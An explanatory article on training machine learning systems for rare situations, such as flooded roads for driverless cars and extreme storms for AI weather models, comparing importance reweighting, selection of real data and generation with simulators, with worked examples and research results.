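# Training on rare situations: generating them with simulators compared with selecting or reweighting real data

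## What counts as a rare situation, and three ways to train on more of them

A machine learning system learns little about situations that its training examples rarely or never contain. In driving, medicine and weather forecasting, those can be the situations that do the most harm. Engineers can give rare examples more weight in training, select the most useful examples from the real data they already have, or produce new examples with a simulator or a generative model. Researchers disagree about when using existing data works and when generating new data does, especially for events so rare that nobody has recorded one.

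A flooded road is an example of a rare situation. On 20 April 2026 an empty driverless car run by the robotaxi company Waymo reached a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road in San Antonio, Texas. The car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and kept going, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a filing with the US road safety regulator. The flood swept the car away, but nobody was hurt (The Washington Times, 2026). Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles and, as a stopgap, used weather controls and map changes to keep them off faster roads where flooding was likely. In November it paused service in San Francisco after several cars got stuck on flooded streets during a storm, according to Campbell's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026). A shortage of flood examples may or may not have been to blame for the San Antonio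 incident, since the car did detect the water and the recall filing leaves the box for the cause empty.

Driving software of this kind learns from *training data*: recordings of road scenes, each paired with a right answer, such as the path a good driver took. For each recording a *loss* measures how far the software's output falls from the right answer, and training adjusts the software until the average loss is small. But a fleet drives in some cities and not in others, and mostly in fair weather. The probabilities with which different situations turn up under the process that collected the data form the *acquisition distribution*, written p here. The *target distribution*, q, holds the probabilities that the developer wants training to reflect. That may be the mix that the cars will meet in service, or a deliberately harsher one. The quantity the developer would like to make small is the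 *risk*, the average loss under the target distribution:

R(f) = E_q[ℓ(f(x), y)]

Here f is the software, x a scene, y the right answer and ℓ the loss.

The *support* of a distribution is the set of situations to which it gives nonzero probability. *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems* (Fang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) lists four ways in which the supports of the training and target distributions can relate: they match, the training support is wider, the target support is wider, or the two partly overlap. If a fleet stays in the garage whenever it rains, floods lie outside the support of p, and a longer log of the same driving will never contain one. Floods are rare but inside the support if the fleet drives in all weather, so a long enough log will probably contain one.

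### Rare classes and rare cases

Much of the older research on rarity is about something narrower than rare situations. Weiss (2004), in *Mining with Rarity*, separated rare classes from rare cases. A *rare class* is a labelled category with few examples, such as the satellite images containing oil slicks in one dataset he cites, which make up only 41 of 937. A *rare case* is a small region within the space of possible inputs, and it needs no label. If the task is to detect cancer from blood tests, the readings that go with an unusual form of cancer are a rare case. In an artificial example Weiss drew, four of the minority class's five subgroups were rare, and so was one of the majority class's two. Counting the examples in each class would not reveal these rare subgroups.

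The flooded street is one of these hidden cases. A driving dataset can have labels for cars, pedestrians and lanes but none for standing water, so a flood is an odd example of the very common category "road". From here on, *rare case* means any situation with low probability under the acquisition distribution, whether or not it has its own class label.

Rarity depends on the distribution it is measured against. Weiss used the training data, but noted that the underlying distribution would be better if it were known. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026) introduced *KITScenes LongTail*, a set of 1,000 nine-second driving scenes, and used an older public dataset, nuScenes, as the reference. It ranked kinds of scene by frequency and counted whatever fell beyond the most common 80% as "long-tail", the field's usual name for the many situations that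 each occur seldom. Night driving qualified because 88% of scenes were in daytime, though it would be common in data from a taxi firm that works nights.

Weiss also asked whether rarity is absolute or relative. A case that makes up 1% of a thousand records has ten examples, which may be too few to learn from. A case that makes up 1% of ten million records has 100,000 examples, which is plenty, but the common cases still far outnumber them. A developer can correct that imbalance by changing the proportions, but doing so does not help when a case has only ten examples, or none.

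### How easily a sample misses a rare event

Cases well inside the support still go missing by plain chance. Take an event with a probability of one in a million per sample, and collect a million independent samples. Each one misses the event with probability 1 − 10⁻⁶, so all of them miss it with probability

(1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000 ≈ e⁻¹ ≈ 0.37.

If an event has a probability of 10⁻⁶ per sample, the chance of seeing it at least once in n samples reaches 95% when (1 − 10⁻⁶)ⁿ falls to 0.05, at about three million samples. That many samples would contain three examples on average. Collecting a hundred examples would take a hundred million samples on average.

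Doctors use the same calculation in reverse to estimate how common an event could be when they have not yet seen it. If the event has not occurred in n observations, they can be 95% confident that its true rate is at most about 3/n. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch (1995) credits this rule to the statistician Hanley and applies it to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had died or lost a limb through injury to a major blood vessel. Depending on the size of the series, the absence of such cases was compatible with a true rate of 4 in 1,000 or one as high as 12 in 100.

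Driving fleets collect far more data than surgeons do, but they can still miss rare events. Waymo (2026) reported that its cars had covered nearly 200 million miles without a driver by February 2026. If every mile were an independent draw, an event that happens once in 100 million miles would still have had about a 14% chance of never appearing in that record. Miles are not independent, because one storm floods many streets of a city at once and a dry year floods none. This clustering makes an empty record more likely.

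### Reweight, select or generate

The least intrusive method is to keep the data as they are and give the rare records more weight. The developer multiplies each record's loss by an *importance weight*, the ratio of that situation's probability under the target distribution to its probability under the distribution that the sample came from. A weight of 20 has roughly the same effect as including twenty copies of the record. Both are forms of *oversampling*, which means showing a model a kind of case more often than it occurs in deployment. Weiss objected that copying "introduces no new data" and that a model can end up fitting the quirks of a single duplicated record. Uneven weights also make estimates less precise. The *effective sample size* measures this loss as the number of equally weighted examples that would give an equally precise estimate.

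A developer with more data than the training run needs can instead select from it. *Subset selection* means training on a chosen part of a fixed dataset, also called *data pruning* when the aim is to drop uninformative examples. *Retrieval* means searching a large existing dataset for real examples that fit a stated need. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes retrieval at Waymo, which ran hand-written rules and a multimodal language model over logs of 6,391,012 miles and kept 6,888 miles, or 0.1%. Human reviewers then kept about 30% of that, or 0.03% of the whole. The released dataset has 4,021 segments under eleven headings, including construction zones, vehicles cutting in, and debris such as animals or furniture. Retrieval works best for situations that someone has thought to specify. Flooding is not one of the eleven headings, for example, so a flooded road would have to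 fall under "others" or be among the scenes that staff picked by hand.

The third response is to make the missing examples. A *generator* is any system that produces new examples on request, whether built from equations and rules or trained on data. A *physics simulator* computes events from written equations of how the world works, while a *world model* is a generator learned from data that predicts how a scene unfolds in response to actions or instructions. With many learned generators, a developer can also use *guidance*, which steers the model towards a wanted property, such as deeper water, as it produces an example. Of the three responses, only this one can add a *gray swan*, an event that is physically possible but absent from the record, to the training set.

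Waymo has such a world model, built on Google DeepMind's Genie 3. Because Google DeepMind trained Genie on a very large and varied collection of videos, Waymo's engineers can generate scenes that the fleet never recorded. The examples Waymo published in February 2026, about two months before San Antonio, include a flooded suburban cul-de-sac with furniture floating in the water. They show that the model could depict a flood, but not whether the driving software had practised on such scenes or whether the simulated water behaved like real water.

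Someone also has to decide how often a generator produces each kind of example. *Learning To Simulate* (2018) treats this as an open question and suggests that copying real frequencies may not be the best use of a simulator when the important events are rare. *Scenic* (2020), which presents a programming language for describing scenes to a simulator, trained a car detector on data that deliberately over-represented images in which one car largely hides another. The detector improved on those images and got no worse on ordinary ones.

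### One small dataset, treated each way

In this invented example, a developer holds 1,000 records of road surfaces: 900 dry, 90 wet, 10 with a shallow flood that a car can drive through, and none with a deep flood, where the car should stop. The fleet meets deep floods at a rate of one in 100,000 records, so they are inside the support of p, but a log of 1,000 records has a 99% chance of containing none. The developer wants training to reflect a harsher mix, with 8% deep floods.

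| Road surface | Records in the log | Target share | After reweighting | After selection | After generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 900 | 45% | weight 0.5 each, 450 in all | 100 | 900 |
| Wet | 90 | 27% | weight 3 each, 270 in all | 90 | 90 |
| Shallow flood | 10 | 20% | weight 20 each, 200 in all | 10 | 10 |
| Deep flood | 0 | 8% | no record to weight | 0 | 80 generated |
| Total | 1,000 | 100% | 920 | 200 | 1,080 |

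Reweighting gets the first three rows exactly right. Its total is 920 instead of 1,000 because the data contain no records of deep floods, which should account for the other 80. The ten shallow floods now dominate, and the effective sample size falls from 1,000 to about 168. Software trained this way has heavily weighted examples of slowing down for water but no examples of stopping for it.

Selection discards 800 dry records, so each pass through the data takes a fifth of the compute, and shallow floods rise from 1% to 5% of the examples. The data still contains no deep floods. If the developer can also search an archive of a million records from the same fleet, retrieval should find about ten real ones.

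Generation fills the empty row for deep floods. Adding 80 generated scenes brings deep floods to 7.4% of the data. If the developer also keeps the weights on the real records, the weighted total is 1,000 and every row matches its target share, so the methods can be used together. But the quality of the deep-flood row depends on how accurately the generator models deep floods.

### The dataset, the process behind it and the generator's output

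Arguments about these methods often confuse three things. *Synthetic minority data is redundant or invalid* (2026) gives them separate symbols: a population P, a finite dataset D drawn from it, and the density g of what a generator trained on D produces. In the toy example, the population is the fleet's acquisition distribution p, where a deep flood has probability one in 100,000. Its frequency in D is zero, and its probability under g depends on the generator.

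Reweighting can account for deep floods on average, even though D may suggest otherwise. The importance weight of a deep flood is 0.08 divided by 0.00001, or 8,000. About one log in a hundred will contain such a flood, and in that log a single record will have a weight of 8,000, against 920 for all the other records combined. Averaged over many logs, the weight on deep floods comes to exactly the missing 80, but this average is of little help to a developer who has only one log.

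If p gives deep floods no probability, averaging does not help either. Fang and colleagues proved that when the target's support extends beyond the training support, the weighted loss is below the true risk for every possible model, because the missing region contributes nothing to it. They also ran a small experiment with red and blue points spread over four squares, using training data from only the two squares on the left. Weighted training did well on all four squares with one arrangement of the colours but failed completely with another. With no training points on the right, a classifier gets that side correct only if the boundary it learned on the left happens to fit there too.

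A generator trained only on D does not draw new samples from p. Gu, Zhang and Wang (2025) point out in *Beyond the Norm*, a survey of synthetic data for extreme events, that two common types of learned generator, generative adversarial networks and variational autoencoders, tend to produce typical examples and represent extremes poorly. Ten thousand outputs from such a generator could well contain fewer floods than ten thousand new drives. Other generators use sources beyond D. Waymo's draws on video from far outside the fleet, and a physics simulator draws on equations, so g can give probability to situations that are absent from D and even outside the support of p.

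*Synthetic Data, Information, and Prior Knowledge* (2026) treats reweighted data as a synthetic distribution, along with the bootstrap, a standard statistical technique that redraws records from a dataset at random to gauge uncertainty. On that view, a developer who reweights, selects or generates data is replacing the raw data with a distribution of their own making, and has to justify it for the task at hand. Reweighting and selection keep that distribution on recorded examples, but a generator can produce new ones, and the developer then needs evidence to support them. *Should I use Synthetic Data for That?* (2026) sets the condition that the added source must carry information about the target that the original dataset lacks. Eighty deep floods from a generator trained only on the 1,000 records above would be unlikely to meet that condition.

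## Why a model may need to see rare situations more often than they occur

In the flood example, the developer wanted deep floods to make up 8% of training, although they appear in only one of every 100,000 scenes the fleet encounters. People who prefer to reweight real data and those who prefer to generate new data can both defend showing the model floods this often, mostly with the same arguments. The simplest is that some mistakes do far more harm than others.

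### Average loss and expected harm

A standard loss does not account for the consequences of an error on the road. Suppose a developer tests two versions of the driving software on the same million scenes, ten of which are deep floods. The developer counts a needless hard brake as 1 unit of harm and driving into a deep flood as 100,000.

| | Needless hard brakes | Deep floods entered | All mistakes | Total harm |
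|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 1,000 | 10 of 10 | 1,010 | 1,001,000 |
| Version B | 1,100 | 1 of 10 | 1,101 | 101,100 |

If every mistake counts once, version A is better, because it makes 91 fewer. But version B does about a tenth of the harm.

In general, let p(s) be the probability of a situation s, e(s) the chance that the software gets it wrong, and c(s) the harm if it does. Then

expected harm = Σ p(s) · e(s) · c(s)

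Training that counts all mistakes equally ignores c(s). A developer can include it by training on a target distribution in which each situation has a probability proportional to p(s) · c(s). In this example, deep floods contribute 0.00001 × 100,000 = 1, and all other scenes together also contribute about 1. By this standard, deep floods should make up about half of the training mix, well above the 8% mentioned earlier.

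The answer depends heavily on the severity figure, which somebody has to choose. That figure matters only when the software has to trade one kind of mistake against another, because a version that got every scene right would have both the lowest average loss and the lowest harm.

### Waiting for dangerous events

Developers cannot simply stage the events missing from their data, because some, such as hurricanes, are impossible to stage and others would endanger people. An engineer can test a car's response to a pedestrian with a foam dummy but not with a real child, and a hospital cannot leave an infection untreated to record its late stages. A scene that is safe enough to stage usually lacks part of what made the real one dangerous.

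Waiting for rare situations to occur takes a long time. *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2022) estimates that a car that drives as safely as a human would have one fatal crash about every 100 million miles, citing a 2016 study by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, a US research institute. At that rate, such a car would have about two fatal crashes in the nearly 200 million driverless miles that Waymo had reported by February 2026. Collecting a hundred examples would take 10 billion miles, about fifty times Waymo's total.

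Showing that a car is safe also takes a lot of driving. By the 3/n rule, a fleet would have to drive 300 million miles without a fatal crash to show, with 95% confidence, that its fatal crash rate is no worse than one per 100 million miles. That was impractically far for any test fleet in 2016, but Waymo has now driven about two-thirds of it. Liu and Feng note that some commentators want driverless cars to be up to 100 times safer than human drivers. That would mean about one fatal crash per 10 billion miles, which would take 30 billion miles to show by the same rule. Fleets are therefore getting close to the mileage needed for a comparison with the average human driver, but they still drive far too little to supply many examples of the worst crashes.

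### The curse of rarity

Liu and Feng's main argument is that rare events are hard to learn from even when the data contain some. Training adjusts the software's internal numbers in small steps. At each step the computer works out, for every scene in a batch, in which direction and how far each number should move to improve the result. This quantity is the *gradient*, X. The software follows the average gradient over the n scenes in the batch:

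μ₁ = (1/n) Σ Xᵢ

Over many batches, this average equals the true gradient μ. Its typical error in any one batch depends on its variance, σ₁²/n, where σ₁² measures how much the gradient varies from scene to scene.

Liu and Feng then divide all situations into normal events, A, and safety-critical events, B, such as crashes and near misses. They assume that normal events contribute nothing on average, because their gradients point in different directions and cancel out. All of μ then comes from B, so one could in principle set the normal gradients to zero:

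μ₂ = (1/n) Σ Xᵢ · 1_B(xᵢ)

Here 1_B equals 1 for a critical event and 0 for a normal one. The new estimate is also correct on average, and its variance σ₂²/n is never larger than that of μ₁.

To say how much smaller it is, Liu and Feng add a further assumption, that the squared size of a gradient is independent of whether the event is critical. If ρ is the proportion of critical events, this means E[X² · 1_B] = ρE[X²]. The proof then fits on one line:

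σ₂² = ρE[X²] − μ² ≤ ρ(E[X²] − μ²) = ρσ₁²

So σ₁² is at least σ₂²/ρ. If one event in a million is critical, the normal events inflate the variance at least a millionfold.

In a toy case that meets both assumptions, every critical scene has a gradient of +1, and every normal scene has +1 or −1 with equal chance. With one critical scene in a million, the true gradient is 0.000001. In a batch of a million scenes, the typical error of μ₁ is 0.001, a thousand times the true gradient. It takes a trillion scenes to bring the error down to the size of the true gradient, but only a million if the normal gradients are set to zero. The argument for oversampling is that a developer who could draw critical scenes directly would learn the right direction from a single one.

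Both assumptions are strong, and they suit different stages of training. Liu and Feng defend the independence assumption by pointing to the start of training, when the software's random initial settings make gradients vary in much the same way for every kind of scene. But at that stage the software can still learn a lot from ordinary scenes, such as how to stay in a lane, so their gradients do not cancel. Once it has learned ordinary driving, those gradients roughly cancel, but they are also likely to be small, which breaks the independence assumption. If gradients from ordinary scenes are a hundredth the size of those from critical scenes, their squares are a ten-thousandth the size, and the inflation falls from a millionfold to about a hundredfold.

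Somebody also has to identify the critical events, which Liu and Feng acknowledge is difficult in practice. Crashes alone are not enough, because the software also needs examples of cars avoiding crashes. Even when a crash is recorded, the software may learn nothing about safety from the seconds before anything went wrong.

The theorem does not help when the data contain no critical events, because μ₂ is then zero. Liu and Feng suggest that future systems might reason from normal events to rare ones, as human drivers seem to do after less than 100 hours of training. Weather researchers have tested whether a learned model does this.

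### A weather model trained without strong storms

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, tested whether FourCastNet, an AI weather model, could still forecast strong tropical cyclones after they removed such storms from its training data. Tropical cyclones, which include hurricanes and typhoons, range from Category 1 to Category 5, the strongest. Stronger storms have lower air pressure at the centre. FourCastNet uses the current state of the whole atmosphere to predict its state six hours later, and repeats this step to forecast several days ahead. It learns from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather, using data from 1979 to 2015.

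The researchers made five training sets and trained five models on each, starting from different random points. Training each of the 25 models took about a week on four specialised chips. The researchers then tested the models on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023, counting a storm as Category 5 if its pressure in ERA5 stayed below 970 hectopascals (hPa) for at least 12 hours.

| Training set | What the researchers removed | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
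|---|---|---|
| Full | Nothing | Fairly good, but somewhat too weak |
| Random | A quarter of the samples at random, sparing the strong storms | About as good as the full set |
| No strong storms | Every sample with pressure below 988 hPa anywhere in the tropics, also a quarter | Much too weak, barely getting below 980 hPa |
| No strong Western Pacific storms | Samples below 988 hPa in that ocean basin only | Many storms well below 970 hPa, but worse than the full set |
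| No strong North Atlantic storms | Samples below 988 hPa in that ocean basin only | Many storms well below 970 hPa, but worse than the full set |

The 988 hPa threshold removes roughly the storms of Category 3 and above, so the third group of models trained only on weaker ones. In 2023, Hurricane Lee's winds rose by 85 mph in 24 hours. The researchers ran 255 forecasts of Lee for each training set, using five models and 51 slightly different starting conditions. Almost all the forecasts from models trained on the full and random sets reached Category 5 pressure, about a day late. All the forecasts from models trained without strong storms had Lee weakening at first, and none went below 980 hPa in five days.

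The forecasts showed a moderate storm, with no sign of an error. Such false negatives are the most serious kind of error for a storm warning. When the researchers started forecasts from a storm that was already stronger than any in the training set, the models weakened it towards the intensities they were trained on.

Standard tests would not have revealed the problem, because the models trained without strong storms were about as accurate as the others on global and tropical weather, on Category 1 and 2 storms, and on the paths of the Category 5 storms. The smaller amount of data was not the cause, since the random set had just as many samples removed.

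The reduced data did contain very low pressures, in mid-latitude storms. But those storms have different physics, with a looser link between low pressure and high wind, and they did not help. Strong tropical storms from another ocean helped, but only partly. In 3 of the 13 Western Pacific test storms, models trained without strong storms from that basin did about as well as models trained on all the data. So the models could generalize from one region to another, but not from weak storms to strong ones.

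Sun and colleagues also checked whether the forecasts obeyed a basic balance between wind and pressure. Near the centre of the storm, forecasts from the model trained on the full set and the model trained without strong storms both violated this balance, which suggests that the failure came from missing examples rather than missing physics. Reweighting cannot add events that are absent from the data, so they suggest adding strong storms simulated with physics-based models.

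Sun and colleagues tested only one model on one kind of extreme. They expect other AI weather models to share the weakness because they learn in a similar way, but describe the wider implications as speculative.

### Events that are new in one place

In April 2024, a record rainstorm hit Dubai. In the ERA5 dataset, about 60 mm fell in 12 hours, averaged over an area 100 km across. The most that fell there in 12 hours during the training period of two AI weather models, FuXi and Google DeepMind's GraphCast, was 33 mm. *Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports that GraphCast predicted 55 mm five days ahead. FuXi got the timing right but its peak stayed below 33 mm, although its one-day forecast reached 44 mm.

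The researchers argue that GraphCast succeeded through *translocation*, meaning that it learned from similar storms in other places, rather than through extrapolation. Storms of the same type had brought as much rain or more elsewhere in the northern hemisphere, up to 126 mm in 12 hours. GraphCast's prediction for Dubai draws on conditions across most of the globe, so it could have used what it learned from those storms. The researchers did not retrain GraphCast without them, which would have been very expensive, so this explanation is less well supported than the FourCastNet result.

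The five heaviest storms of this type from 2020 to 2023 brought 90 to 100 mm of rain in 12 hours. GraphCast predicted only 30 to 60 mm, although its training data contained heavier storms. Rarity may not be the only cause of these low forecasts, because AI weather models also tend to smooth out small, intense features.

Newer AI models forecast some aspects of cyclones well. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) compared three AI models with the physics-based ensemble of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) on 178 tropical cyclones. An *ensemble* is a set of forecasts that together show the range of possible outcomes. The best AI model, Google's WeatherNext 2, forecast a storm's location better than the ECMWF ensemble for about 90% of the 41 storms from 2025 that the researchers could score. But the peak winds it predicted were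 still too weak, especially in the first days of a forecast.

That is good evidence that AI models can forecast dangerous storms, but weak evidence about kinds of storm missing from their training data. The researchers included every cyclone that reached hurricane strength, whether or not it resembled the training data. A storm's path also depends mostly on large-scale winds, which are not rare. FourCastNet predicted the paths of Category 5 storms well even without training on any, but it got their strength wrong.

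An AI weather model can do worse than a physics-based model on one rare kind of typhoon path and better on another. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) compared the AI model Pangu-Weather with ECMWF's physics-based model on 104 typhoons. Pangu-Weather's position errors were 13.5% smaller on the 83 typhoons with ordinary paths and 9.4% larger on the 14 that turned suddenly, but 32.9% smaller on the seven that looped, the rarest group. With groups this small, chance could account for part of the difference, but rarity alone does not determine how well a model does.

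### Record heat, cold and wind

Record-breaking weather allows a much larger test. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, found the most extreme values from 1979 to 2017 for each place on land and each month of the year, then collected later cases that broke those records. The year 2020 alone had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, counting each place and time separately. Most of the AI models beat ECMWF's physics-based model on average weather, but the physics-based model did better on the records at nearly every forecast length. The AI models' errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the old record. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the AI models have a structural problem with extrapolation.

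Other researchers disputed this within six months. The models in that test each issue a single forecast, and they are trained to predict the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose tomorrow's peak could be anywhere from 36 to 42 °C, with an average of 39. A perfect forecast of the average would be 39, but it would look three degrees too low if an analyst later picked out only the days that reached 42. The more extreme the days picked, the larger this gap. A single run of a physics-based model is not designed to predict the average, so it is less affected. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) reports that, after the same statistical adjustment to every model's forecasts, GraphCast and FuXi were the most informative about extremes in most settings.

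Testing ensembles avoids the problem. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compares two AI ensembles with ECMWF's physics-based one on heat in 2022. Three days ahead, the AI ensembles' probabilities for record heat scored 21% and 24% better. Between 39% and 45% of the records were hotter than every member of the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9% to 17% for WeatherNext 2. The AI models also did better against measurements from 5,778 weather stations, though by a smaller margin. Their advantage depended heavily on the reference data and became inconsistent when the researchers used ERA5 as the truth.

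Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) tested forecasts further beyond the old records in *Beyond the record*. Two days ahead, four AI ensembles scored 18% to 34% better than the physics-based one at the level of the old heat record, and 55% to 62% better at two standard deviations of the yearly extremes above it. Results for wind were mixed, and one AI model was worse throughout.

However, about 99% of WeatherNext 2's gain on heat at the level of the old record came from giving less probability to records that did not happen. When heat exceeded the record by two standard deviations, its forecasts were 18% worse than the physics-based ones. Only 28 cases were that extreme, and neighbouring ones may belong to the same heatwave.

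The result may also differ between heat and cold. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) covers four events far outside the training climate. The error of ECMWF's own AI model hardly grew with more extreme heat in the 2021 Pacific Northwest heatwave, but AI models did substantially worse in the Texas freeze of the same year.

These results weaken the general claim that AI models fail on record-breaking events, but they do not overturn the FourCastNet experiment, because the studies define a record separately for each place. Van Velthoven and colleagues note that a new local record may resemble weather that the model has seen elsewhere, as the Dubai storm did. Wessel and colleagues do not rule out limits on extrapolation, and suggest more experiments that remove extreme events from the training data. A weather model learns from the entire planet, so it has more chances to have seen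 something similar than a car fleet that operates in a few cities.

### What the extra attention might cost

Oversampling rare cases leaves a smaller share of training for common ones, so it could worsen performance on them. The FourCastNet experiment contains a mild test of this. Its random set dropped a quarter of all samples but kept every one with a strong storm, which raised the share of strong-storm samples from about 25% to about 33%. Accuracy stayed about the same on both ordinary weather and Category 5 storms. But each sample covers the whole globe, so even one with a hurricane is mostly ordinary weather. The car detector in *Scenic*, which improved on partly hidden cars without getting worse on ordinary images, is closer to the driving case.

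The other worry is over-caution. Liu and Feng warn that too many false alarms, or overestimating how often other road users behave dangerously, would make a driverless car overly conservative. Expected harm can account for this, as long as needless stops count as harm. A version C of the driving software that braked hard in all million scenes would enter no floods, but its 999,990 needless stops would do almost as much harm as version A's ten floods. If driving into a flood counted as 1,000 units of harm instead of 100,000, version B would still do less harm than version A (2,100 units against 11,000), while version C would do about 90 times as much as version A.

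A developer who oversamples floods has to check for false alarms on ordinary roads as well as missed floods, and can correct for the exaggerated flood frequency after training. Models can also over-warn without oversampling, even when they are physics-based rather than learned. In Van Velthoven and colleagues' comparison, the physics-based ensemble forecast heat two standard deviations beyond the record about eight times as often as it occurred. Two of the four AI ensembles forecast it more than twice as often as it occurred, and the other two about a third less often than it occurred.

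## The case for reweighting and selecting real data

Researchers who prefer real data accept that a model may need to see rare situations more often than they occur, but they object to inventing the extra examples. A recording of a flooded street captures how real water moves and reflects light, and how other drivers in that city respond when a road floods. The label is the path the recorded driver took, and the recording shows whether the car got through. It may also contain something no engineer would have thought to put into a simulator, such as a rubbish bin drifting across a junction.

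*A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (2026) treats recordings from real vehicles as the foundation of training because they capture regional driving habits and natural interactions between road users. It also notes that the recordings are expensive and that which situations they capture depends on chance. Labels from real driving can be wrong too, since a human driver may handle a flood badly, but a reviewer can watch the recording and see what happened.

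Another argument is that developers waste much of the real data they have. Bronstein, Srinivasan and colleagues (2022), in *Embedding Synthetic Off-Policy Experience for Autonomous Driving via Zero-Shot Curricula*, looked at a random sample of Waymo's driving logs. In about half of the clips, Waymo's car was the only road user moving. In another quarter there was other traffic, but not necessarily close enough to affect the car. On this view, developers should correct those proportions by selecting or reweighting clips before simulating new scenes.

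### Importance weighting

The standard reference for giving rare recordings more weight is Shimodaira's *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift* (2000). With q for the target distribution and p for the acquisition distribution, the importance weight of a situation x is

w(x) = q(x) / p(x)

The developer wants the average loss under q but has only records drawn from p. Writing ℓ(x) for the loss in situation x, the weighted average over p is

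E_p[w(x) ℓ(x)] = Σ p(x) · (q(x) / p(x)) · ℓ(x) = Σ q(x) · ℓ(x) = E_q[ℓ(x)]

The p(x) cancels, so the weighted loss of any given model equals, on average, its loss under q(x). This requires p(x) to be above zero wherever q(x) is, which is called the *support condition*. The failure in Fang and colleagues' experiment came from violating this condition. The method also assumes that the right answer for a given scene is the same under both distributions.

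In *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021) recount a warning from Shimodaira's original paper that if the model can represent the true relationship exactly, weights may have no effect, and with plenty of data the ordinary unweighted fit is the best one available. Weights matter most when the model is too simple. For example, a straight line can't match a curve everywhere, and the weights determine where the errors fall.

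### The price of uneven weights

Being right on average is little comfort to a developer with one dataset. Cortes, Mansour and Mohri (2010), in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, worked out how far a single weighted estimate can stray. The average weight under p is always 1, and the average squared weight is

d₂ = E_p[w²] = Σ q(x)² / p(x)

so the variance of the weights is d₂ − 1. For losses between 0 and 1, Cortes and colleagues proved that with probability at least 1 − δ

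true risk ≤ weighted average loss + √(2 d₂ log(1/δ) / n) + 2M log(1/δ) / (3n)

where n is the number of records and M the largest possible weight. Without weights, d₂ and M are both 1. Since d₂ appears divided by n, the main error term for n weighted records is the same as for n/d₂ ordinary ones. That is the effective sample size, which a developer can compute from the weights in a dataset:

n_eff = (Σw)² / Σw²

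If 10 of 10,000 records are rare and rare cases make up half of the target distribution, each rare record gets a weight of 0.5 / 0.001 = 500, and each common one gets 0.5 / 0.999, or about 0.5. The weights add up to 10,000, and their squares add up to about 2.5 million, almost all of it from the ten rare records. The effective sample size is therefore 10,000² / 2.5 million, or about 40.

The effective sample size is 40 because half of the estimate is now an average over ten rare records. If single losses have variance σ², that average has variance σ²/10, and halving it divides the variance by four, which gives σ²/40. The common half adds almost nothing to the error, so another 10,000 common records would leave the effective sample size at 40, while ten more rare ones would double it.

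The cost depends on how far the developer pushes the mix:

| Target share of rare cases | Weight on each rare record | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (as collected) | 1 | 10,000 |
| 1% | 10 | 9,250 |
| 10% | 100 | 925 |
| 20% | 200 | 246 |
| 50% | 500 | 40 |

Raising the share of rare cases tenfold, to 1%, loosens the bound very little. At 50%, the true risk can exceed the weighted estimate by up to 0.49 under the bound with δ = 0.05, on a loss that ranges from 0 to 1, compared with 0.025 for the unweighted data.

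Cortes and colleagues also showed that a tighter proof could not remove the penalty. If the candidate models include one that is always wrong, then with some small fixed probability the error for at least one model is at least √((d₂ − 1) / 4n). In a simulation, weighted training succeeded when the clusters of training points were 0.75 times as wide as the test clusters, but when they were 0.3 times as wide, the error stayed near 50% even with 5,000 training points, because a few outlying points carried enormous weights. For bell-shaped distributions like these, the variance of the weights is finite only if the ratio of training width to test width is above about 0.71.

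A common remedy is to cap the largest weights, but Cortes and colleagues warn that this does not always help. A cap also reduces the emphasis the developer wanted to put on rare cases. If the 10,000 records contain no rare cases, giving such cases a weight of 500 has no effect.

### Why weights can fade in large networks

The mathematics so far concerns estimating a loss. Training a large neural network raises a separate problem. Such a network can often get every training example right, so it doesn't have to accept errors on some examples to avoid errors on others.

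Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell photographs of cats from photographs of dogs, with 5,000 of each. They varied the relative weight of the two classes from 256:1 to 1:256, using 17 weightings. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network labelled as dogs, but after 1,000 passes through the data there was no clear relationship. Byrd and Lipton also compared the labels that networks gave to each test image, using a vote of nine runs to decide the label for each weighting. On average, 82% of the weightings agreed on an image's label, compared with 78% of runs that differed only in their random starting point.

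The explanation lies in the shape of the usual loss. Let z be the *margin*, a number that says how strongly the network's output favours the right answer. For large margins the standard loss is close to e^(−z), which never quite reaches zero. Once every example is on the right side, training can still lower the loss by making all the margins larger, and it keeps doing so. A weight w changes the loss on an example to

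w · e^(−z) = e^(−(z − ln w))

Giving an example a weight of 500 is therefore equivalent to lowering its margin by ln 500, or about 6.2. That is a big change when margins are around 5 but a negligible one when they are in the thousands.

Wang and colleagues give a more visual explanation for simple networks that draw a straight boundary. Earlier theory had shown that long training moves this boundary towards the position that leaves the widest gap to the nearest points on either side. Giving a point a weight of 500 is the same as placing 500 copies of it on one spot, which does not change where the widest gap is. Oversampling by repeating records fails for the same reason. Once a network has reached this stage, adding a rare record can shift the boundary only if the record is in a new place.

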